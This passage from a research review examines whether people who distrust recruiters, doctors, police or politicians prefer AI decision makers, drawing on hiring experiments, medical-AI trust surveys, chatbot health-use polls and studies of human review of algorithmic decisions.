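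This compares experienced bias more directly than the studies of imaginary jobs can, but the human group had only 22 people. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. The survey also included many other questions, so one difference of this size could have appeared by chance. The two groups gave similar ratings for the fairness of the interview as a whole.

Fear of gender discrimination is also unlikely to explain most of the 78% who chose the AI. About 6% of applicants reported such discrimination after a human interview. Even if all of them had expected it and chosen the AI to avoid it, they would make up less than a tenth of that group. More people may have feared discrimination than experienced it, and the question didn't cover other kinds, such as discrimination by age or region. But the AI offered limited protection against any of them. Although applicants avoided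 a live conversation with a recruiter, a recruiter still had the recording and transcript, made the final decision, and could reject an applicant because of her accent.

Expected advantage and fear of bias are hard to separate, because an applicant who thinks a recruiter is biased against her also expects to do better with an AI. An experiment could separate them by telling applicants that the human and the AI made offers to people like them at the same rate. Applicants who cared only about their chances would then have no reason to prefer the AI, but those who wanted to avoid prejudice for its own sake still would.

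Choosing an interviewer could also hurt an applicant. Chicago Booth reports that when employers infer ability from an applicant's choice of interviewer, weaker applicants fare worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. If employers came to see choosing the AI as a sign of weak English, a strong applicant who chose it to avoid a sexist recruiter would be penalized too.

### Does working under an algorithm change people's minds?

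Applicants in the Philippines were about as satisfied with the AI as with human recruiters. But a field experiment in early 2023 gives a reason to doubt that people will come to accept machines as judges once they have been judged by one. More than 1,500 American online workers applied for a task that paid $3 instead of $1. Either an algorithm or a named member of staff supposedly decided who was suitable, but the researchers actually made the decisions at random. Several days later, posing as a different employer, the researchers asked the workers whether algorithms should replace humans in decisions such as parole, police patrols and food assistance.

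Being assigned a task by an algorithm had no detectable effect on these opinions, whether or not the worker got the better-paid task. Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but they didn't seem to connect this experience with public policy. Reading favourable expert comments about AI during the task, by contrast, made workers more supportive of algorithms in government days later.

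Workers who lost the better-paid task made similar complaints about both kinds of boss. Some wrote that an algorithm couldn't know them personally, and others that the staff member had no idea who they were. Only 15% of participants were familiar with ChatGPT at the time of the experiment, and only a few dollars were at stake, so working under an algorithmic manager for a whole career might have a different effect.

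### Applicants who walk away

An applicant who dislikes both the recruiter and the machine can look for another job. Experiments that require a choice between the two leave out this option, and the behavioural evidence is least favourable to machines when people have it. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which the researchers told some people that AI would match them with employers. This group was about a quarter less likely to take part than people who expected a human to do the matching or who heard nothing about who would do it.

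In the Philippines, by contrast, only about 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. But everyone interviewed had already applied and been invited, and a human would make the decision. An applicant may tolerate a machine as the next step toward a job she wants but stay out of a market where she thinks machines sort the applicants.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied a different form of automation with more than 3,000 real applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Some applicants were asked to do an asynchronous interview, in which they recorded answers online with no interviewer present, while others got a live online interview or no interview. Compared with no interview, the recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and the live one reduced it by 17.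 These figures imply that about 85% continued without an interview, 68% with a live one and 40% with a recorded one. The live group had only 94 people.

Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. In a separate vignette experiment, Avery and colleagues found that people saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competition, because they assumed the employer had invited more candidates. If women had seen the absence of an interviewer as protection from bias, they should have been more likely than men to complete the recorded interview.

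However, the 45-point drop combines recorded interviews that Avery and colleagues assigned to AI evaluation with those they assigned to human evaluation, so it does not isolate the effect of being judged by a machine. Applicants may have minded talking to a camera more than they minded whether an AI or a person evaluated the recording.

Some of the applicants who left would probably have done better with a machine. When professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same completed interviews, the AI gave higher scores to women and to racial minorities that are underrepresented in technology, while the recruiters gave higher scores to men and to White and Asian applicants. Using the AI's scores to make shortlists raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points and the share of minority candidates by over 7. The AI's scores also predicted applicants' careers a year later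 at least twice as well as the recruiters' did. A woman who expected recruiters to undervalue her would have had good reason to want the AI's evaluation, but she could get it only by finishing an interview that most applicants abandoned.

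## Do patients who distrust doctors prefer medical AI?

Patients and doctors usually want the same result, unlike the two sides in a traffic stop, a bail hearing or a job interview. A patient who distrusts doctors may believe that they don't listen to her, take less care with people like her, or order whatever earns the hospital money. She has no obvious reason to expect any of this from an AI that examines a photograph of her mole. But the hospital may run the AI, and the AI may have learned from the decisions of the doctors she distrusts.

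Unlike a driver or a defendant, a patient who distrusts doctors can go home and describe her symptoms to a chatbot that has no connection to the hospital. Most experiments on distrust and medical AI were done before this was possible, and they tested an AI that worked within the health system.

### Measuring mistrust before showing the machine

In *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, Lee and Rich (2021) measured participants' distrust before they read about a machine, which most studies of police and courts did not do. They recruited 187 Black and white Americans online, 45% of them Black, and gave them the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale. Its twelve statements concern how doctors and health workers treat people of one's own ethnic group, for example whether doctors have that group's best interests in mind. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more mistrust, Black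 participants averaged 3.93 and white participants 2.55. In earlier research that Lee and Rich cite, people with higher scores were less likely to seek health care, so the scale seems to measure something that affects behaviour.

A week later, the same people imagined using an online service that screens for skin cancer. They would photograph their skin, upload the pictures and get the results by email. Half read that a dermatologist would examine the pictures, and half read that an AI would. The descriptions were almost identical, and in both the examiner had learned from an extensive set of images. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the decision and how fair it was. Lee and Rich split the participants into two groups at the median mistrust score.

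| Medical mistrust | Rating | Physician | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Trust | 5.78 | 4.98 | −0.80 |
| High | Trust | 5.01 | 4.66 | −0.35 |
| Low | Fairness | 5.99 | 5.18 | −0.81 |
| High | Fairness | 5.17 | 4.81 | −0.36 |

The pattern is closest to levelling. Mistrust was associated with 0.77 points less trust in the physician and 0.32 points less trust in the AI, so the gap was smaller among mistrustful people mainly because they trusted the physician less. This isn't substitution, because even the high-mistrust group rated the AI slightly below the physician. If anything, mistrustful people trusted the AI a little less than other people did, which suggests some spillover.

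Lee and Rich conclude that mistrustful people saw the AI and the physician as equally trustworthy, because the gap of −0.35 was not statistically significant. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +0.2, which includes the −0.80 gap among trusting people. Mistrustful people could therefore favour the physician just as much.

Lee and Rich tested each group separately, which Gelman warned against, and don't report whether the two gaps differ reliably from each other. The calculation below is this report's own, from their published means and standard errors:

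difference between the gaps = −0.35 − (−0.80) = +0.45

standard error = √(0.16² + 0.16² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.36

The difference is about 1.2 times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.26 to +1.16. If mistrust had no effect on the gap, chance would produce a difference this large in about one study in five. The result is nearly the same for the fairness ratings (0.45, with a standard error of 0.33). The interaction, b3 in the regression from the first section, is therefore unproven. If the true difference is 0.45, a study would need around 950 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

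The "high mistrust" group also wasn't very mistrustful. Its Black members averaged 4.47 and its white members 3.94 on a 7-point scale with a midpoint of 4. If the gap between the AI and the physician changes linearly with mistrust, the group averages suggest that the AI would overtake the physician at a score of about 6. Few people score that high, and the estimate is very rough because the slope is uncertain. Still, the study provides little evidence about people who deeply distrust doctors, who may be the most likely to prefer a machine.

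The effects of race and mistrust are also hard to separate in this study, because Black participants made up 73% of the high-mistrust group and 20% of the low-mistrust group. Lee and Rich found no significant evidence that race changed the effect of the decision maker, but their sample was too small to settle that question or the one about mistrust.

### Who suspects the AI?

The averages may hide two opposite reactions. Lee and Rich also interviewed 21 people, 17 of whom had medium or high mistrust scores, and asked what they thought of medical AI before showing them a description of any AI system. Six people, three Black and three white, said that AI could not be unfair. Another six, all Black and with medium or high mistrust, worried that it would be biased. No white participant brought up bias unprompted.

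Some Black participants who distrusted medicine saw AI as a way to avoid prejudiced doctors, while others expected AI to be biased too. One woman said that a doctor might be biased against some race or gender without knowing it, and that she wouldn't face this with an AI. A man with the highest mistrust score in the study wanted to know who the developers had tested their system on, because sensors had once had trouble detecting dark skin.

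The second reaction involves more than distrust of doctors carrying over to AI. Someone who asks whether a skin cancer detector works on dark skin is asking about its ability, and good evidence could answer her question. The interviewees wanted such evidence. All of them found it reassuring to read that the AI had trained on 129,450 images and performed as well as 21 dermatologists, though several of the more mistrustful ones then asked how many of the images showed darker skin.

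Promises worked less well. After reading that the programmers were committed to fairness, the woman who had thought AI couldn't be prejudiced began to worry that it could be. Fifteen of the 21 participants liked the description with a more specific promise, to prevent racial bias and other inequality, best, but the most mistrustful tended to doubt it. The man with the highest mistrust score called it "lip service" unless the makers gave the service free to people of colour, or at least tested it on them.

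Several interviewees didn't distrust their own doctors. A Black woman with high mistrust said she had mostly seen Black or other minority doctors and felt she had been treated fairly. Another Black woman thought her good experiences might be partly because she had seen few white doctors. They mistrusted the medical system, or doctors they hadn't met. For them, as for Gaozhao and Wright's Black participants, a different person might help more than a machine. The scale can't distinguish patients like these from patients who distrust every doctor they have had.

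### Reading about unequal care

Lee and Rich measured distrust that people already had, while Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) tried to create it in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*. In 2020, they ran four experiments on triage, which is deciding which patients get scarce treatment first, with 2,819 participants after exclusions. Participants imagined that they had severe shortness of breath during the COVID-19 pandemic and that two nearby hospitals were running low on equipment. A doctor made triage decisions at one hospital, and an algorithm made them at the other.

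In the first experiment, a random half of the participants also read that African Americans were 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths. The passage said the cause was unclear, but that some evidence showed white doctors under-diagnose African American patients. All participants then rated which hospital they would go to, from 1 (definitely the doctor's) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's). The third experiment repeated this. The fourth asked for a simple choice and mentioned only the higher death rates of Black, Latino and Indigenous Americans, without suggesting that doctors were biased.

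| Experiment | Participants | Didn't read about inequality | Read about inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2020) | Black | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| 1 (May 2020) | White | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| 3 (June 2020) | Black | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| 3 (June 2020) | White | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| 4 (November 2020) | Black, Latino or Indigenous | 21% chose the algorithm | 33% chose the algorithm |
| 4 (November 2020) | White | 17% chose the algorithm | 20% chose the algorithm |

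The largest shift was among Black participants in the first experiment, whose average answer moved from a clear preference for the doctor to the middle of the five-point scale. Their answers had a standard deviation of 1.45, slightly more than if equal numbers had picked each point (1.41), so they were evidently divided rather than indifferent, and some must have firmly preferred the algorithm. In the fourth experiment, two-thirds of the minority participants who read about unequal death rates still chose the doctor.

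Among participants who didn't read about inequality, Black participants were no keener on the algorithm than White ones, and both groups averaged about 2.0. Yet Black Americans tend to have much more medical mistrust, as Lee and Rich's scores illustrate. Long-standing mistrust apparently didn't make them favour the algorithm unless something reminded them of the reason for it.

In the second experiment, which concerned class, Bigman and colleagues told half of a group of Singaporean university students that over 95% of the country's COVID-19 cases were among its lowest-paid foreign workers, who lived in crowded dormitories. This raised the average preference for the algorithm from 1.96 to 2.41. Students who placed themselves low on the social ladder moved towards the algorithm, while those who placed themselves high didn't. Doctors hadn't caused the crowding, so the students had little new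 reason to distrust them in particular. Perhaps a reminder that society is unfair is enough to move people towards algorithms, which would fit Wu's finding that people who attribute inequality to external causes favour them.

#### How solid are these results?

Bigman and colleagues predicted that people disadvantaged by an inequality would react more strongly. The first two experiments supported this, but the interaction was not significant in the third (p = 0.097) or the fourth (p = 0.299). Pooling the first three gave an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.57 in the more cautious of two analyses. Disadvantaged people probably do react more strongly, but this is not established.

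In the third and fourth experiments, even the overall effect of reading about inequality depends on which participants are counted. Bigman and colleagues had said in advance that they would exclude people who failed various checks, including a question about whether the passage had mentioned disparities. With everyone included, the effect was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086 and p = 0.073). Either analysis can be defended. People who never took in the passage couldn't react to it, so including them makes the effect look smaller. But people who read about inequality and people who didn't would fail that question for different reasons, so excluding those who failed can leave two groups that differ in more than what they read.

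The same passage had about half as much effect on Black participants in late June as in May (0.55 points against 1.07). Bigman and colleagues suggest that the protests after George Floyd's murder may already have made everyone think about inequality. If so, Black participants who hadn't read the passage should have favoured the algorithm more in June than in May, but their average barely changed (2.02 in May and 2.05 in June). Their other suggestion, that people had become less afraid of overcrowded hospitals, fits the numbers better.

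It isn't clear that distrust explains the effect. The third experiment measured belief in doctors' authority, for example by asking whether a patient who disagrees with a doctor's orders has a duty to obey them anyway. Reading about inequality lowered Black participants' belief in that authority from 3.34 to 3.05 on a five-point scale, and participants who believed in it less were more favourable to the algorithm. But the drop in belief accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.55-point increase, or about a tenth. The experiment also included a standard measure of trust in physicians, which did not explain the effect. This result is one of the most important in the paper for the distrust hypothesis, but it is mentioned in a footnote, with the details left to the supplement.

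Trust and authority are different, because a patient can trust her doctor's skill and honesty without feeling obliged to obey him. Self-interest could also explain a preference for the algorithm. A Black patient who has just read that people like her are dying at a higher rate may choose whichever hospital seems more likely to give her a ventilator. Bigman and colleagues reply that White participants also moved towards the algorithm, which was true in the first experiment, but in the other three, people who weren't at a disadvantage showed no clear change.

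### When the health system runs the AI

Bigman's participants knew only that a hospital used the algorithm. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, described the AI in more detail and got a different result. In early 2021 they asked 2,675 Americans, oversampling Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American people, to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea. In this scenario, their family doctor let them choose between a specialist called Dr. Williams and Med-X, a clinic built around a company's diagnostic AI.

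After weighting to match the population, 52.9% of respondents chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI. The AI's share is high, but half the respondents had read that studies proved it more accurate than specialists, and many had read other points in its favour.

A statement about racial bias, which should have appealed to anyone who fears prejudice, had no clear effect on whether respondents chose the AI. Half of them read that research suggests human physicians can be biased by racial stereotypes, and that the AI's makers had designed and tested it to avoid this. The statement multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 1.10 among all respondents and by 1.17 among Black respondents, but both figures are compatible with no effect. Proven accuracy multiplied the odds by 1.48.

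Several differences may explain why a passage about biased doctors influenced Bigman's participants but not Robertson's. Bigman's passage came with alarming death rates, and bias in triage could be fatal. Robertson's respondents were choosing a specialist in a calmer situation, and the sentence about race was often one of several assurances. Like the mistrustful people Lee and Rich interviewed, they may also have discounted a promise from those offering the machine.

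Black respondents had lower odds of choosing the AI than White respondents with the same level of trust (an odds ratio of 0.73). Before adjusting for trust, the ratio was 0.84, a difference that could be due to chance, so Black respondents as a whole may not have been less willing to use the AI. The difference grew after the adjustment because Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to trust AI companies (57% against 49%), and people with that trust were more likely to choose the AI.

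Robertson and colleagues measured respondents' trust in their own provider, in hospitals and in AI companies, each on a scale from −5 to 5. People who trusted AI companies more were clearly more likely to choose the AI, with each extra point of trust multiplying the odds by 1.29. People who trusted their provider or hospitals less were also slightly more likely to choose it, as the distrust hypothesis predicts (odds ratios of 0.96 and 0.95 per point of trust), but neither relationship was significant at the usual threshold.

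On these figures, someone who distrusts doctors but not technology companies would be slightly more likely than average to choose the AI, as the hypothesis predicts. But distrust is often general, and for a person one point more distrustful of all three, the odds of choosing the AI are about 15% lower (1 ÷ (0.96 × 0.95 × 1.29) ≈ 0.85).

People were more likely to choose the AI clinic when it offered 45 minutes with a trained counsellor who would listen to them, which multiplied the odds by 1.27. In interviews before the survey, several patients, especially those who weren't White, had recalled times when the health system hadn't listened to them or had treated them badly. If patients are unhappy about being ignored, a machine alone doesn't solve that problem, and they may care more about the counsellor than about who or what makes the diagnosis.

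#### Trusting the hospital with the machine

*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) offers the clearest sign in medicine that distrust of institutions spills over to AI. It reports a national survey of 2,039 American adults from June and July 2023. Of those surveyed, 65.8% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that the system would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them.

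People with high general trust in the health system had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. For example, if 20% of people with low general trust expected responsible use, about 52% of people with high trust would. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had lower odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly (odds ratio 0.66) and to protect them from harm (0.57). Knowing that AI can recommend treatments made no clear difference, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the distrust.

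The wording of the question partly explains the connection, since someone who doesn't trust a hospital is unlikely to trust it to use AI responsibly. Like the Home Office's facial recognition survey, this one didn't ask people to compare AI with a human alternative. The result about discrimination is more informative because the analysis adjusted for general trust. Among people who trust the system equally, those who have experienced discrimination tend to expect it to use AI less responsibly.

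Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) comes closer to comparing AI with the doctors people have now. Pew surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and asked whether bias based on patients' race or ethnicity is a problem in medicine. It then asked those who called it a major or minor problem whether greater use of AI in diagnosis and treatment would make it better or worse.

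| Adults | Bias is a major problem | AI would make bias better | AI would make bias worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 64% | 40% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 42% | 50% | 19% |
| Asian (English-speaking) | 39% | 58% | 15% |
| White | 27% | 54% | 12% |

In every group, more people expected AI to reduce bias than to worsen it, which supports the idea behind the distrust hypothesis. But Black adults, the group most likely to call bias a major problem, were also the least hopeful that AI would reduce it. Among people who saw bias as a problem, the share expecting AI to reduce it exceeded the share expecting AI to worsen it by 15 percentage points for Black adults and 42 points for White adults.

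The explanations people gave match the two reactions in Lee and Rich's interviews. Of those who expected AI to reduce bias, 36% said it is more neutral and consistent than people or free of human prejudice. Of those who expected AI to make bias worse, 28% said it reflects human bias or learns from biased data. Expecting less bias is also different from wanting AI in one's own care. Among Black adults, 57% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, compared with 65% of White adults and 69% of Hispanic adults. Pew Research Center notes that experts have questioned how accurate such systems are on darker skin.

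### Turning to a chatbot

The share of Americans who trust physicians and hospitals fell from 72% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, according to *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, but two surveys don't show a rise in acceptance of medical AI. When Yam and colleagues repeated a December 2022 question in June 2026, 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment, the same share as before. In an Ohio State University poll, openness to AI in one's own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%, according to CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*. Many other things changed in those years, so these trends are only weak evidence against the idea that distrust of doctors makes people want AI in their care.

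People have begun to consult AI outside the health system. A poll of 1,343 adults by KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 32% had asked an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. These people made a real choice, whereas the experiments used imaginary hospitals and clinics, and the chatbots don't belong to doctors. They should therefore be the best group in which to look for people who turned to AI out of distrust.

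Two surveys asked users why they used AI. KFF asked about "major reasons" over the past year. In late 2025, West Health and Gallup asked recent users about their reasons in the past 30 days (West Health, *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of*, 2026).

| Reason for asking AI about health | Survey | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted quick answers | West Health | 71% |
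| Wanted quick or immediate information or support | KFF | 65% |
| More comfortable looking things up privately | KFF | 36% |
| A provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past | West Health | 21% |
| Couldn't afford a provider | KFF | 19% |
| No regular provider, or couldn't get an appointment | KFF | 18% |
| Thought AI as reliable as a provider | KFF | 18% |
| Too embarrassed to talk to a person | West Health | 18% |
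| Couldn't access a provider | West Health | 16% |

In the West Health survey, speed mattered most to recent users of AI for health information, but 21% said they had turned to it because they felt a provider had dismissed or ignored them. This is the most direct evidence that bad experiences with doctors lead people to use AI. But only 25% of adults in the survey had ever used AI for health information, so at most about 5% of adults (21% of 25%) had recently done so for this reason.

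Others use AI because they have trouble seeing a doctor. Among users under 30, 38% told KFF that a major reason they used AI was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. In the West Health survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with at least $180,000. These people may think highly of doctors but be unable to see one, so their use of AI doesn't show that they prefer it.

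Distrust of doctors and lack of access to them often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults. People without health insurance were more likely than insured people to get health information from chatbots, and less likely to call the information they got from health care providers highly accurate (47% against 67%). They may use chatbots because they distrust doctors or because they can't afford to see one. People who rarely see a doctor have also had less chance to build up trust.

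KFF found that uninsured adults were as likely as insured adults to have used AI for physical health, but about twice as likely to have used it for mental health (30% against 14%). Black adults were also more likely than White adults to have asked AI about their mental health (21% against 12%), but not about their physical health. If a general distrust of doctors explained these gaps, they should have appeared for physical health too. The cost of therapy, the stigma of asking for it or a shortage of therapists who share the patient's background might explain the difference, though KFF notes that race, age and insurance are related to one another.

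#### Using a chatbot without trusting it

Even people who use chatbots for health information don't necessarily trust them more than doctors. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that a third of recent users trust the health information AI gives them, a third distrust it, and only 4% trust it strongly. In *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery*, 92.3% of respondents trusted a physician's diagnosis of a serious illness, and 14.6% trusted ChatGPT's. In the same study, people with less trust in the health care system and in government health advice were somewhat more likely to use AI for health, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance (p = 0.200).

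Most people who use AI for medical questions also see doctors. In West Health's survey, about 84% of recent users had seen a provider, and more than half had used AI for research before or after a visit. Many seem to use the doctor to check the chatbot. The patients in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with their physician and less when it didn't. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that when the AI and the doctor disagreed, people rarely sided with the AI, and most asked for an explanation or went to another physician. People who thought the AI's assessment matched their doctor's also tended to trust the doctor more, so those who consult AI may just as easily trust doctors as distrust them.

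A patient who distrusts her doctor can't use him to check a chatbot's advice in this way. She might believe the chatbot, or she might doubt both. Among recent users, 14% told West Health that they had skipped a visit because of what an AI said, and she could be one of them. West Health estimates that about 14 million people did this, but 14% of the 66 million adults it says have ever used AI for health would be about 9 million. Some of those who skipped a visit may not distrust doctors and may have stayed home because the AI told them that a rash was harmless.

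Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, writes that researchers still know almost nothing about patients who use general chatbots for their health, though some of the relevant data may already exist. West Health and Gallup asked the same people whether a provider had dismissed them, whether they trusted the AI's information and whether they had skipped a visit. Comparing those answers would show whether patients who felt dismissed trust the chatbot more than other users do, or use it only because they have no doctor who listens.

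## Does a human reviewer make a machine's decision more acceptable, and to whom?

Human review means any arrangement in which a person approves, checks or can overturn a machine's decision. A patient can arrange it herself by asking her doctor whether a chatbot's advice is sound, but a driver ticketed by a red-light camera needs the city to provide it. The city could have an officer study the photographs and decide whom to fine, have the camera propose each fine and an officer approve it, or mail the fines automatically and have an officer hear appeals.

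Human review might make the fines more accurate, but it could also make them more acceptable without changing any of them. Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept that a decision maker has the right to decide. It can differ from normative legitimacy, which is whether the decision maker actually has that right. Political scientists often divide perceived legitimacy into three parts: whether people think citizens had a say, the process was fair, and the result is good. The driver might agree that the camera prevents crashes and still resent that nobody asked her neighbourhood about it.

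### What a politician's approval adds

In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer survey panel read about one of three ways for the European Union to set its annual budget. In the first, politicians decided alone; in the second, an algorithm decided alone; and in the third, an algorithm proposed a budget and politicians passed it. Participants rated the process they read about on five-point scales. The table shows how far ratings of the two processes with an algorithm differed from ratings of the one with politicians alone.

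| Rating | Algorithm alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians approve |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| It will achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

The algorithm alone did worst on every rating. Adding politicians' approval recovered about 80% of the loss in fairness and all of the loss in acceptance, but only about half of the loss in citizens' say. That makes sense, since a politician who signs a budget drafted by an algorithm hasn't consulted any voters. In the last column, only the −0.26 differs significantly from zero. The fairness figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.26 to +0.12, so the reviewed algorithm could still be somewhat less acceptable than politicians alone.

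Participants rated politicians only 1.90 out of 5 on average for giving citizens a say, and they thought they would have even less influence over an algorithm. Evidently, a low opinion of the humans in charge doesn't necessarily make a machine look better, at least on average.

In a 2021 online experiment by Naomi Aoki, announced in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, simply being told that humans were still involved in an AI system's decisions initially made people trust it more. But that assurance comes from the institution that runs the machine, and the mistrustful patients whom Lee and Rich interviewed tended to doubt promises of that kind.

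### How much the reviewer has to do

A reviewer can reconsider every case or simply approve whatever the machine decides. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested whether people care about the difference. They recruited 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk and gave each three stories. In one, the police forecast violent assaults to decide where to search everyone for weapons. In the others, a school chose which applicants to admit, and an immigration authority decided where to send refugees.

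Each participant saw the same one of four arrangements in all three stories. In one, a human decided alone. In another, an algorithm decided and no human could override it. In the other two, a human made the final decision after seeing the algorithm's assessment, and either also analysed every case (full review) or did so only sometimes and usually relied on the algorithm (light review). Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

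| Story | Human alone | Full review | Light review | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.30 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Across the three stories, full review raised the algorithm's rating by 0.56 points. Light review, in which the reviewer mostly went along with the algorithm, raised it by 0.20 points, about a third as much. Participants rated light review about as fair as a human deciding alone. This suggests that an agency could use light review to save staff time without seeming less fair, and that the public may not insist on careful review.

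Participants also rated full review as fairer than the human alone, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. They rated the algorithm alone as least fair even though they expected it to be about as accurate as the human alone, so they seem to have disliked something else about it. But all the average ratings were above the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average participants considered even the algorithm alone more fair than unfair.

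The participants were 63% male and worked for pay on a website, so they may have been more comfortable with algorithms than most Americans.

### What people want the human for

In a 2018 German survey, 73% of people did not want algorithms to make decisions without a human check. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), who cite this figure in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, suspect that such answers begin as unease, for which people then find reasons. They also propose a more specific explanation, that people value a human's freedom to set a rule aside when it doesn't suit the case.

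To test this, they had pairs of participants earn money at a tedious computer task, in which each participant moved sliders to the middle of a scale. The computer then doubled the earnings of one member of each pair at random, so that there was something to argue about when the pair's money was divided. Other participants, the deciders, had already voted for rules of division, such as equal shares or payment by merit, and a lottery had picked one of their votes. The workers didn't know which rule had won, but for 10 cents they could choose who would apply it:

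- a decider who was free to replace the rule after seeing the pair's results
- a decider who could replace the rule but would lose a fee of €10 by doing so
- a computer that would apply the rule automatically

In the first of two studies, people preferred a human with discretion to an algorithm that rigidly applied a rule. The second found that people valued the human's freedom to depart from the rule, rather than having a human decide as such. Hidden bias in the algorithm can't explain these results, because the algorithm only applied a rule that humans had chosen.

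This fits the ratings for light review, where reviewers always had discretion even though they rarely used it. People may also want a human involved because it gives them a sense of control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted the government more when they read about the benefits of using AI for routine tasks. When they read instead about the tensions of delegating to AI, they trusted the government less than if humans did the work, and they felt a greater loss of control.

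Discretion is an advantage only if the person who has it is likely to use it well. The workers in the slider experiment had no reason to think a decider disliked them. But the driver who distrusts the police does have such a reason, and she hoped the camera would remove the officer's discretion.

### When people distrust the reviewer's institution

Distrust could therefore reduce the benefit of review or even reverse it. The benefit is the machine's rating with a reviewer minus its rating alone. Suppose people rate a reviewed camera halfway between their ratings of the camera alone and of the officer who reviews it. The invented ratings from the start of the report then give these results.

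| Group | Officer | Camera alone | Camera with review | Benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low distrust | 70 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| High distrust, substitution | 35 | 50 | 42.5 | −7.5 |
| High distrust, levelling | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| High distrust, spillover | 50 | 30 | 40 | +10 |

If distrust leads to substitution, adding a human reviewer makes the camera less acceptable to the people most worried about the police. If it leads to levelling, the reviewer makes no difference to them. If it leads to spillover, the reviewer raises acceptance as much among them as among trusting people, but their acceptance of the reviewed camera is still 20 points lower.

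Apparently nobody has directly tested whether people's distrust of an institution changes how they respond to human review of a machine's decisions. A test would have to measure that distrust, then randomly vary whether someone from the institution reviews the decisions. The experiments on human review, including those published in 2025 and 2026, have not done both, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence.

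The best clue is Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's story about police searches. People rated the human alone and the algorithm alone virtually the same, which looks like levelling. They suggest that police abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd, had reduced trust in officers. Full review by a police officer still raised the algorithm's rating by 0.52 points, nearly as much as full review did in the stories about schools (0.59) and refugees (0.58). If people simply averaged the ratings of the human and the algorithm, a police reviewer should have added nothing.

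The averaging assumption is therefore probably wrong. People seem to value a second opinion even when they don't think much of either source. Adding the algorithm to the police officer also raised the rating by 0.52 points, which supports this interpretation, whereas adding it to the school's admissions board raised the rating by only 0.14, which could be due to chance. Participants may have wanted the algorithm to check the officer as much as the other way round.

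But the experiment compared reactions to three stories and didn't measure trust in the police, so the participants who distrusted officers most could have reacted quite differently from the average. The story also gave them little reason to prefer the algorithm, since the search would be the same whoever ordered it. A red-light camera, by contrast, would spare the driver a police stop even if a person reviewed its decisions.

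Black participants, who made up about a quarter of the sample, rated the procedures as fairer overall than other participants did, mainly because they expected the procedures to be more accurate. That comparison combines all four arrangements, so it doesn't show whether Black participants valued a reviewer more or less than others did.

A more recent experiment, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), did measure trust. Two of the three researchers had also run the EU budget experiment. They surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Participants read about a plan to choose sites for wind turbines. Either an AI or a council of citizens proposed the sites, and officials at a regional authority then approved them. People thought citizens had slightly less say with the AI (by 0.23 on a five-point scale), but they rated the two processes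 about equally on fairness, results and acceptance.

Participants also reported how much they trusted politicians, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how the ratings changed with each point of trust, after adjustment for age, gender, education, trust in AI and opinions of wind power.

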